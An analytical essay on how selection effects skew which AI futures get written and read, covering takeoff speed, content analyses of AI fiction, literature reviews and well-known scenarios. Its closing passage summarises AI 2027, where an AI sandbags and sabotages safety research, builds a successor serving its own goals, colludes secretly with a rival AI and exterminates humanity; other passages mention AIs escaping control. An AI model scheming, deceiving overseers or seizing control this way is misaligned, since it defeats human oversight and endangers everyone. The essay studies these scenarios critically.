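# Selection effects in the writing and circulation of AI futures

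## What AI scenarios are and how selection can skew them

An AI scenario is a text that narrates how artificial intelligence (AI) and the world around it develop over stated future years. Governments, research groups and individual authors write scenarios, which range from a page to a whole book, and many people learn from them how advanced AI might unfold. Some kinds of future are more likely than others to be written about, published and read, so the scenarios that reach readers are not a random sample of possible futures. This is a selection effect, in which the observed cases differ from the full range of cases because of how they came to be noticed.

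The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British planning document, contains five short scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, a market correction temporarily reduces growth, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors. In Take-Off, leading systems outperform expert humans at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. Decades of scientific breakthroughs arrive within years, the United States and China are in an arms race, and the AI systems resist control because of concealed goals they acquired during training. Both scenarios start from the same present and end in 2030. The office did not estimate which is likelier, but a film studio would probably choose Take-Off.

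### Four purposes

Authors write scenarios for different purposes, and the purpose determines whether a gap between story and reality counts as a fault. A forecaster tries to describe what will probably happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) name predictive accuracy as their goal in *AI 2027*. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* sets a strict standard for such forecasts: they should follow the rules of probability, and their authors should not work as a novelist would.

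Someone writing a warning wants readers to take a danger seriously and picks one path to it as an illustration. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story of human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they caution in its online *Resources for Part II* that the story "isn't a prediction". They point out that each choice in such a story may look plausible even though the whole path is very unlikely. (Ten independent steps, each 80% likely, have a combined probability of about 11%.) They do claim to predict the ending, because they think many paths lead there.

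The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also wrote *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks should happen. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from 2030 to 2040. The group considers the scenario plausible enough to aim for, which is a much weaker claim than that it will occur.

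A planning exercise, such as the British one, usually includes several contrasting futures, and officials test a policy against each. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends using this method alongside forecasting, because neither AI experts nor experienced forecasters have predicted AI reliably.

Readers do not always follow these labels. Inference Magazine's reviewer of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convince. Someone who hears the plot of a warning secondhand may well take it for a forecast.

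### Takeoff, explosions and gradual change

The name Take-Off comes from the field's term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes many years. The difference matters mostly because a slower takeoff gives people more time to do things such as notice a problem, pass a law or retrain for another job. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", so that governments would have time to deal with the consequences.

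The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the explosion by its speed, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. In their account, AI systems take over a growing share of AI research and so enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again.

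Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues capture this with a number r, the returns to research effort, for a world in which AI does all AI research. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce can make up for it, and progress fades. If r is 1, the pace holds steady, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

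Other obstacles may well slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power, suitable training data may run short, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed. They also judge that productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. In Ord's mathematical analysis, AI ability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time taken by each cycle of self-improvement shrinks towards zero. He also allows for milder outcomes, in which self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress or soon fizzles out. AI researchers remain divided on whether an explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The hypothesis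 is serious, so an explosion in a story does not by itself prove distortion.

A scenario's speed is separate from whether it has a decisive moment, meaning one event or choice that settles the long-run outcome, such as a treaty, a theft or a boardroom vote. *AI 2040* has a slow path to superintelligence, but the delay depends on action by two governments. In a gradual future, AI changes the world through many small steps, with no decisive moment, and the result may be good or bad. An ordinary future is a gradual future in which institutions adapt and the outcome is neither catastrophe nor utopia. It can still be eventful. In Slow Burn, which comes close to an ordinary future, a market falls and populist parties campaign against AI.

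The line between gradual and decisive scenarios can be unclear. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page from their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a world in which progress accumulates slowly and people patch each problem as it comes. Things are mostly fine until "some Tuesday", when AI systems acting together become able to cut humanity out. Nearly everything in the sketch is gradual, but that Tuesday is a decisive moment, so a researcher sorting scenarios would have to decide which feature to classify it by.

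### From possibility to memory

*Existential Risks*, by Bostrom, describes an extreme selection effect. Only people whose ancestors escaped extinction can look back on history, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that humanity is hard to wipe out. Selection among AI scenarios is less absolute and happens in more stages. Someone has to imagine a future, write it down and publish it, and then readers have to pass it on and remember it. Some kinds of future are more likely than others to get through each stage.

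People imagine the future using ideas they already have. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) observes that tropes older than the present technology guide thinking about AI, from helpful superintelligent machines to robot armies. People can also fail to imagine extremes such as human extinction, which nobody has lived through. The essay *Cognitive biases* points out that people tend to treat the small hazards they have experienced as an upper limit on what can happen.

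Yudkowsky and Soares are unusually frank about how practical constraints shaped the writing of their story. They chose its setup because it is "plausible and easy to write", and they began it as soon as possible because a near start requires fewer invented details. They had no room for ten stories with different routes. They expect the real future to be full of messy, contingent details that would make a story confusing and less believable. This account covers only one book, but they had no obvious reason to invent such an admission, and the pressures they describe would act on anyone who tries to narrate the future.

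Publication depends on money and permission. Avin notes that novelists and scriptwriters make money by entertaining people, especially when production costs are high, and he sees no reason to expect entertaining stories to predict the future well. Official scenarios face other obstacles. The Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until 2025, a long delay given how fast AI changes.

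Once published, scenarios compete for attention. Fergnani, in *Why Public Intellectuals Promote an Overly Simplistic Future*, asserts that utopias and dystopias are sure to attract more notice than a careful and "likely more boring" comparison of several scenarios, but he does not measure this. Avin makes a similar complaint, borrowing the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe discussion that swings between the two extremes and neglects the space in between.

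Memory is the last filter. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. Bostrom calls this good-story bias. His example of a neglected, boring future is sudden extinction without warning, which would make a poor film. Since a disaster can be severe without being dramatic, correcting for good-story bias might raise the estimated risk of disaster. Another online essay, *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, compares the film *Contagion* with the pandemic that arrived nine years later. The real virus took about four months to spread far enough to trigger lockdowns around the world, and it caused far less panic than the one in the film. The essay calls the real course of events "mundane", which is hard to accept for a disease that killed millions,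 but the contrast in pace and plot is fair.

### The arithmetic of selection

A short formula shows how much such filters can do together. Let p be the probability of a kind of future, and let s be its selection weight, meaning how readily a future of that kind gets through all the stages compared with other kinds. Its share of what readers see is

share = p·s ÷ (the sum of p·s over all kinds of future)

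In an invented example, dramatic futures have a probability of 20%. Authors are 5 times as likely to write about a dramatic future as about any other, and a dramatic text, once written, is 4 times as likely to circulate as other texts.

| | Dramatic futures | All other futures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight from writing | 5 | 1 |
| Weight from circulation | 4 | 1 |
| Selection weight, s | 20 | 1 |
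| p·s | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of what people read | 4/4.8 = 83% | 0.8/4.8 = 17% |

If 200 of 1,000 equally likely futures are dramatic, and authors write up 5% of the dramatic ones and 1% of the rest, they produce 10 dramatic texts and 8 others, so 56% of the texts are dramatic. If each dramatic text then gets 400 readers and each of the others gets 100, the dramatic texts account for 4,000 of the 4,800 readings, or 83%.

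The 20 in the table is the selection ratio, which is how many times more likely one kind of future is than another to be written about and read when the two are equally probable. Several weak filters can combine to produce a ratio that large. For example, five stages that each favour drama by 1.8 to 1 multiply to about 19. Filters can also offset each other. If cautious publishers rejected half of the dramatic manuscripts and none of the others, the ratio would drop to 10 and the dramatic share to 71%.

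Nobody in this example lies or exaggerates. Even if every author honestly stated the probability of their scenario, four-fifths of the shelf would still be dramatic. One possible cause is a taste for excitement. Another is that authors' priors, the probabilities they gave to different futures before writing, lean towards dramatic outcomes, so they write about futures they sincerely think are likely. In the formula, s includes both causes, and a reader has to estimate s before working back from the shelf to p.

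### Skewed compared with what

A set of scenarios can only be skewed relative to some standard, and there are at least three. The most obvious is probability, by which each kind of future should make up a share of the set equal to its chance of happening. The invented shelf falls far short of this standard, with a share of 83% where 20% would be right. Real shelves are harder to judge because nobody knows p. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress in which the forecasters only narrowly beat chance, and a later one in which AI experts and proven forecasters debated for months without converging on the size of the risk.

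Another standard is importance for decisions. Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, but said that even about 1% would merit very serious attention because so much is at stake. By this standard, a future's share of the shelf should be proportional to its probability times the weight it deserves in present choices. If a dramatic future deserves 20 times the weight of any other, dramatic futures should make up 83% of the shelf, which is exactly their share of the shelf that was too dramatic when judged by probability alone. If a dramatic future deserves only 5 times the weight, the right share is 56%, and the shelf is still too dramatic, though by much less.

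The last yardstick is breadth, or how much of the range of possible futures the set covers, whatever their likelihood. The Government Office for Science built its 2023 scenarios from five major uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built five scenarios mainly on two questions, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate, and gave each scenario two endings. A single story can cover little of that range. CFG distinguishes *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, from multi-branch sets because it follows one path throughout.

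No set of scenarios can cover every possibility, and the way its makers narrow it reintroduces selection effects. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 variables and 15,116,544 possible combinations, which the researchers reduced to four scenarios by finding clusters in experts' forecasts. The four scenarios therefore reflected what experts already expected, and a search for breadth became partly a judgement of probability. The British set also has a gap, which the Government Office for Science acknowledges. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. Legal, cultural or organisational barriers might instead keep very capable systems from being widely used, but none of the five narratives describes that outcome. A library of catastrophe stories could have the same problem on a larger scale. It might give disaster as much space as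 its importance warrants and still lack breadth if every story reached disaster in the same way.

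## What counts of AI stories and arguments show

Researchers can check whether a real library leans towards catastrophe by gathering texts under a stated rule to form a corpus, then sorting them into fixed categories and counting the results, which is called content analysis. Several teams have done this for fiction, where they can test the widespread belief that stories about AI are mostly dystopian. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risk, has met that belief in her work. In *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, a *Scientific American* article on the MIT Media Lab's site, she recalls that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

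Her complaint is about the pictures that editors chose. Editors could choose the same killer robot every time even if most fictional robots were harmless. To learn what fiction contains, someone has to count stories, and the result depends heavily on which stories they collect and what they record about each.

### Machines chosen by experts

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, analysed 115 AI systems from fiction that appeared between 1912 and 2019. A search for the term "AI" would have missed older stories that predate it, so seven members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, six critics and one writer, helped the team choose the systems. They aimed for a spread of periods and media, and for works with a large social impact or an unusual AI. They kept the original where several AIs were alike, and the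 most distinctive where one story had several. Of the 115 systems, 93 first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, seven in films and three in plays.

Two experts then scored each machine on nine features, including friendliness to humans, consciousness, language ability and human shape. Each score was one of five values from 0 to 1. An animal-shaped AI, for example, got 0.25 for human shape. The two experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) A clustering method then grouped machines with similar scores into four types.

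| Type | Number | Average friendliness | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.84 | Human-shaped, conscious, fluent | Atom in *Astro Boy* |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | A conscious vehicle or tool with a particular job | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | A networked system, often running a facility | Skynet in *Terminator* |
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | Inflexible, with little language or learning | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

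The average friendliness of all 115 AIs, weighted by group size, is 0.73. If more than half had scored 0.25 or lower, the average could not have exceeded 0.63, even if all the others had scored the maximum of 1. Most of these AIs were therefore not hostile, at least in the two scorers' judgement.

The group averages need more careful reading, because friendliness varied widely within each type and the differences between types were not statistically significant. Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity, is in one of the two friendliest groups, and HAL, who kills most of his crew, is classed as a "buddy". More importantly, a machine's friendliness does not show how its story turns out, since a kind robot can live in a ruined world and a murderous computer can lose. The team recorded details such as each machine's tasks, materials and energy source, but had no category for how the story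 ended.

Human-type machines appear in every decade, but infrastructure AIs appear only from 1970 onward, after computers and telecommunications had given writers something to extrapolate from. Osawa and colleagues point to Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, a 1970 story about an AI that runs on the telephone network. Writers seem to have built their futures largely from what they already knew, as Avin's remarks on old tropes would suggest.

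The rule about originals suits a study of the variety of fictional AI, but it makes this corpus a poor guide to how often writers repeat each idea. If one author invented a rebellious robot and a hundred others copied it, the experts would have kept one and discarded the rest. The experts' nationality also affected the selection. Of the 115 machines, 55 came from works first published in Japan and 52 from American ones, which left eight for the rest of the world and for simultaneous worldwide releases. The researchers acknowledge this bias and expect that other countries might show other trends. One of them, Satoshi Hase, also wrote *Beatless*, a novel that supplies one of the infrastructure AIs. A single entry hardly changes an average, but it shows how close the selectors were to the material.

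### Films sorted by their vocabulary

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used films and left most of the sorting to software. They searched the Internet Movie Database for keywords related to robots and AI, found 113 films, and collected a detailed synopsis of each, 565 pages in all. The list is clearly incomplete, although they describe it as all the films that deal with AI. It includes *Short Circuit 2* but not *Short Circuit*. It also includes *The Imitation Game*, a biographical film about the mathematician Alan Turing, and *Edward Scissorhands*. Three franchises make up nearly a fifth of the corpus: *Star Wars* with ten films, *Terminator* with six and *Transformers* with five.

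The software, Alceste, cuts text into short passages and reduces related words to one form, so that "is" and "were" both count as "be". It then groups passages that use similar vocabulary. It classified 73% of the text into six groups, and the researchers studied each group's words and films before naming it.

| Group | Share of classified text | Some typical words | Prominent films |
|---|---|---|---|
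| Antagonist | 27.1% | door, shoot, gun, truck | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22.1% | ship, rebel, imperial, falcon | *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.8% | human, created, artificial, future | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* |
| Production | 14.0% | know, must, enigma, coop | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
| Rule | 11.8% | ask, answer, phone, matrix | *The Matrix* series, *Eagle Eye* |
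| Institution | 8.3% | computer, president, soviet, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

About a quarter of the text falls in the "antagonist" group, and slightly less falls in the group whose name suggests that AI helps people. These names are interpretations, because Alceste does not identify who is shooting at whom. The extracts that the researchers list as typical of the antagonist group include a gunfight in *RoboCop* between a gangster and the policeman Murphy, who is still human at that point in the film. In another, from *Terminator 2*, a robot pushes a boy to safety and fires at his attacker. Other extracts do show machines hunting people, but the group as a whole collects scenes with guns and doors in them.

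The percentages are also shares of text passages, not of films, and a film with a longer synopsis contributes more passages. A long franchise can nearly form a group by itself, because the names of its ships and characters recur from film to film. "Falcon" and "imperial" refer to *Star Wars*, and "coop" probably comes from Cooper, the hero of *Interstellar*.

Combining the two largest groups gives a more reliable result. Together they make up 49% of the classified text, and both are full of combat. Whether the machines fight beside the humans or against them, people settle matters with weapons, usually in a hurry. This is evidence of a bias toward drama more than toward gloom, and drama is the broader form of the suspected bias. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group of similar films without AI. Without one, we can't tell whether the combat is related to AI or is just common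 in expensive films.

Films with friendlier machines may even earn more. Peiro and colleagues recorded each film's worldwide takings and report that the support group consists mainly of films with large budgets and high box-office returns. A count weighted by tickets sold might therefore give the loyal droids of *Star Wars* a larger share than a count of titles or passages would. Selection in writing and selection in circulation could then favour different kinds of machines.

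### Novels sorted by their mood

*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, uses a larger and more mixed corpus of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction to identify the kinds of hope and fear that people attach to AI. *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, a Leiden University master's thesis by Beentjes (2023), reports that Cave and Dihal found that people tend to recognise both the positive and the negative ideas. People hope to live longer, for example, but fear losing their identity. A catalogue like this can show that hopes and fears coexist, but finding out which is more common requires counting the works that express each.

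Beentjes's thesis is closer to a tally, using novels mostly from Cave and Dihal's list. She removed the non-fiction and everything from outside 1950–2015, then kept only the books whose text was available through the Internet Archive, a free online library. She added five others, for a total of 39. The decisive filter, availability, has no obvious connection to how a book portrays AI, but it still left a lopsided collection. Six of the 39 books are by Iain M. Banks, who is known for a series about a prosperous civilisation run by benevolent AIs. Douglas Adams, William Gibson and Peter F. Hamilton wrote three each, so one writer's outlook can shift the result for the whole corpus.

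Beentjes made two lists of about 70 words each, one for helpfulness ("benefit", "support") and one for doom ("destroy", "obliterate"). Words from the helpfulness list made up at least 0.10% of the text in 27 of the 39 books, while words from the doom list reached that level in only two. Beentjes also used a program, designed mainly for social media, that scores the mood of sentences. It found more positive than negative words in 34 books (the thesis's text gives 35, but its table lists 34). By its scores, 25 books end on a positive note, although 27 are less positive at the end than at the start. Beentjes concludes that speculative fiction mostly conveys a positive message about AI and is probably not a major source of public fear.

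This would be a striking rebuttal of the common belief if the measurements could bear it. Beentjes checked samples of the output by hand, with admirable candour, and the checks went badly:

- The program was supposed to pick out sentences about AI. It picked a remark in *Cinder* about the age of a prince, and a line in *The Stepford Wives* about a nice town.
- *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, in which a computer tortures the last five humans, has four sentences with words from the helpful list. In none of them does the AI help anyone. One of them says that the torment would never "serve" to lessen the computer's hatred.
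- *The Ascension Factor* has the highest doom score of all, partly because "Pandora" is on the doom list and the novel takes place on a planet of that name.
- In a test for joy and fear, the program filed the start of the Easter holidays under fear. Beentjes discarded that part of the study.

The closing scores don't measure whether things turn out well. Of the 39 endings, the program rated that of Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* the most positive, although an engineered plague has killed almost everyone. It ranked *The Stepford Wives* second, a story in which husbands replace their wives with obedient robots.

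The word lists were also unequal, because "help" and "support" are common words, while "obliterate" is rare in almost any kind of writing. The helpful list would probably get a higher count even in books unrelated to AI. As with the films, counting the same words in a matching set of novels without AI would show how much of the difference comes from ordinary English.

### Is AI fiction mostly dystopian?

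These counts do not support the claim that most AIs in fiction are hostile, but they are too weak to refute it. The best evidence against it comes from the 115 machines, most of which were not hostile, because the people who scored them knew the stories and agreed with each other. However, the corpus was built for variety, and a random sample of stories from a century of magazines and television might give a different result.

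Researchers at the University of Tsukuba also found variety when they examined AI characters across films, animation, literature and games. *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, the university's announcement of the study, describes a range from simple tools through supportive figures and partners to autonomous agents with their own goals. A role needs only one example to be included in such a list, so the range is compatible with almost any proportion of villains.

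Part of the difficulty is that "dystopian" can describe the machine, its world or the ending. In *WALL-E*, a lovable robot tidies an Earth that people have buried in rubbish and abandoned. *Terminator 2* has a relentless mechanical killer and a fairly hopeful last scene. A coder would class *WALL-E* as cheerful if they looked only at the machine, but as dystopian if they looked at the setting. Researchers scored the 115 machines for character, grouped the films by vocabulary and scored the novels for mood. Nobody in these studies read the stories and recorded whether humanity ended up better or worse off in each one.

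The corpora also overlap, so their results are not independent evidence. *2001: A Space Odyssey* is in all three, as a film or a novel, and is also one of the 15 popular films that *Metaphors of Symbiosis* (Molesworth et al., 2025) interprets for what they suggest about working with AI. *RoboCop* and *WALL-E* are on both film lists too. Scholars tend to choose works that they and their readers already know, so each corpus depends on what people have remembered and forgotten over decades. Famous works will overstate the menace in fiction as a whole if people remember frightening machines longer than dull ones, and understate it if audiences grow fondest of lovable robots. A study of famous works cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

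### Small futures in computing research

Fiction is a recognisable category with databases and critics, but non-fiction about the future of AI is scattered across journals, websites, government documents and books, so what a researcher finds depends even more on where they look. Scenarios at a computing conference, for example, are likely to concern something much smaller than the fate of humanity.

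Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed papers that used scenarios to explore the future of emerging technologies. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 and found 555 records. They excluded 436 after reading the abstracts, often because "scenario" meant something else, such as a set of road conditions for testing a self-driving car. After reading the full papers, they excluded another 60, which left 59.

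AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59, and all but one of those 21 date from 2022 or later. The whole field grew quickly in those years. The library yielded 15 such papers for 2024, against an average of two a year from 2015 to 2020. The researchers sorted all 59 by main purpose:

| Purpose of the scenarios | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what users and others affected need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups to imagine their own technological futures | 12 |
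| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people perceive a new technology | 5 |

Only about one paper in six was mainly about threats. Most of the examples concern everyday uses of AI. One team asked older adults how a voice assistant should behave when it gives them health information. Another explored chatbots for the healthcare needs of migrant workers, and a third had journalists play a game in the style of *Dungeons & Dragons* to find out what they thought of a tool for spotting deepfakes. There is therefore a fair amount of writing about everyday futures, but it appears in conference proceedings that few outsiders read.

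A paper's purpose does not show what happens in its stories. A workshop meant to discover what people value can still produce alarming stories, and one paper in the group on ethical reflection used *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, to teach computer science students. The search would also have missed any paper that narrated a future without a label such as "speculative design" or "scenario writing" in its title or abstract. It could not have included *AI 2027* or the British government's scenarios, because neither is an ACM research paper. Many of the papers' scenarios also seem to sketch a single device in use, without describing how the wider world changes over several years.

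### Arguments gathered by their conclusion

*AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), gives the opposite picture. It covers academic papers on the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or escape its control. In September 2024, the reviewers searched two large scholarly indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms including "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after a close reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded on a coding sheet how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and what it assumed about society.

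The reviewers found a fragmented literature with many bold claims, often backed by little evidence. Papers tended to describe AI in human terms. Some presented it as a competitor to people, with the Turing test or victories at complex games as milestones, while others tied the loss of control to consciousness or feeling. One author supposed that AI would acquire motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. They found much less about infrastructure, the power of large technology companies, or politics.

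If that is right, these papers are too narrow. A future in which a clever machine outwits humanity leaves out the regulators, electricity suppliers and corporate boards whose decisions would shape what the machine could do. But the 81 papers are mostly arguments, and narrative scenarios may be broader. In *AI 2040*, for instance, the outcome depends on what two governments decide.

The reviewers were also far from neutral. They set out to expose hidden assumptions, they think the speculative side of the debate harms the regulation of present-day AI, and they want attention to shift to how AI is built into society. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but a judgement such as "unsubstantiated" depends more on who is reading than a count of countries or dates does. A team that took the risk more seriously might have used the word less often.

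The corpus of 81 papers was collected by searching for texts about extinction or loss of control. It can be used to estimate what share of those texts have some feature, such as an AI with human motives, but not what share of all writing on the future of AI concerns extinction or loss of control, because the search excluded everything else. The 81 papers would look the same if they were drawn from 100 papers on AI's future or from 10,000. The same limit applies to any collection of takeover stories, however carefully they are sorted by speed or by the number of AI systems involved.

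Bareis and colleagues covered only peer-reviewed work, though they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate about AI and existential risk. They left these out deliberately because they thought indexed journals would hold authors to a higher standard of argument. That decision suits a critique of scholarship, but it excludes the places where most of the well-known scenarios appear. *AI 2027* would have been missed in any case, because it came out after the search.

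### The missing tally

Neither of the two non-fiction reviews was designed to count how many scenarios have a fast takeoff, name particular countries or end in particular ways. Claims that scenarios lean toward certain takeoff speeds, countries or endings therefore rest on close reading of individual texts, which can show a pattern in prominent cases but not how far it extends beyond them.

A proper tally would need to choose texts by a rule that ignores how their stories turn out. It might include every text from a given period that narrates the development of AI over stated years. Two coders who didn't know the study's hypothesis could then record the speed of takeoff, the countries involved and the ending, and report how often they agreed, as the scorers of the 115 machines did.

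They would also have to decide what counts as one case. The Centre for Future Generations' set would contribute ten endings, and Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* only one. Counting endings would give great weight to official exercises that deliberately include contrasting futures, while counting readers would give those exercises very little if, as seems likely, far more people have read *AI 2027*.

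## Fast takeoff and single turning points in the best-known scenarios

Without such a tally, comparing well-known texts can at least show how their plots work. The table below covers twelve English-language texts, published between 2019 and 2026, that follow one main line of events and that writers on the future of AI often cite. It leaves out planning sets such as the British government's and includes several slow stories for comparison. The table illustrates the range of well-known plots, but its proportions can't be generalized to all scenarios because the texts are not a sample.

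In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, an AI escapes from a research experiment and soon overpowers humanity. The takeover is slower in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), which includes a biological attack. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and become superintelligent roughly a year later. Aschenbrenner also expects the US government to take charge of the work.

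Other texts describe slower change. In Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until they have little influence left. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) follows fifteen years of change. *Slopworld 2035* (2025), by the blogger titotal, and *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describe serious damage from AI that never becomes superintelligent.

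| Text | Takeoff | Decisive moment | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fast | Committee votes to continue | Human extinction |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Fast | Committee votes to slow down | Prosperity, with power in few hands |
| *AI 2040* | Slowed to years | US–China agreement | Prosperity, with safe superintelligence |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Story stops before it | None | Open |
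| *Situational Awareness* | Fast | US government takes charge | Open |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | Fast | AI escapes from an experiment | AI takeover |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Fast | AI's biological attack | AI takeover, few survivors |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Delayed, then fast | AI escapes its developer | Human extinction |
| *What Failure Looks Like* | Slow | None in one version, a chain of AI failures in the other | Loss of human control |
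| *A History of the Future* | Years | None | Mixed |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Slow | None | Loss of human influence |
| *Slopworld 2035* | None | None | Decline |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | None | None | Economic crisis |

Another coder might classify some of these entries differently. Aschenbrenner's government project, for example, takes shape over many months, so it only loosely counts as a moment. Three of the texts also fall outside a strict definition of an AI scenario, because Kulveit's group and Christiano give no dates and Gwern sets his story in "20XX".

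Still, every scenario in the table with a fast takeoff also has a decisive moment, and only *AI 2040* clearly has a decisive moment without a fast takeoff. *AI 2027* is the best scenario for examining how the two features are connected, because its plot is so detailed.

### How *AI 2027* gets its speed

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues express this speedup as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a week of work with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as three weeks without it. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

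| Date in the story | Leading system | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Helps engineers write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Automates coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the research, with some human direction | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Dominates AI research | 25 |
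| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human at AI research | 50 |

If each multiplier holds until the next one replaces it, OpenBrain makes almost nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in the seven months from March to September 2027. If the multiplier had stayed at 4, it would have made a little over two years' worth. For the plot to move this fast, AI must therefore take over not just coding but the rest of AI research, including the choice of what to study, and each generation must make work on the next one much faster.

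In one scenario, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote it, call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, the change would take five years, which few people would call fast.

The story depends more on how fast takeoff happens than on when it begins. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario on the same timeline, explains that many of its events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. A reader who expects human-level AI later than 2027 can therefore still take the story seriously.

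### How one vote comes to matter

The race begins before AI research takes off. In mid-2026, China's government starts to merge the country's leading AI researchers into a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company about six months behind OpenBrain. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that encode what the system has learned. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By autumn, DeepCent is only two months behind.

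Meanwhile, OpenBrain loses control of its systems without noticing. Training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where someone can check it. The system ends up with goals of its own and plans to build a successor that shares them. It also sabotages the safety research that might expose it. Agent-3, the older system that OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. The company's safety researchers learn of this and circulate a memo about their concerns.

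A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give China the lead. The committee votes 6–4, and readers of the website choose which side wins.

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals, and in 2028 it directs the construction of factories that soon produce a million robots a month. It then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, which both governments mistake for a peace treaty. In mid-2030, the AI that results from the bargain kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

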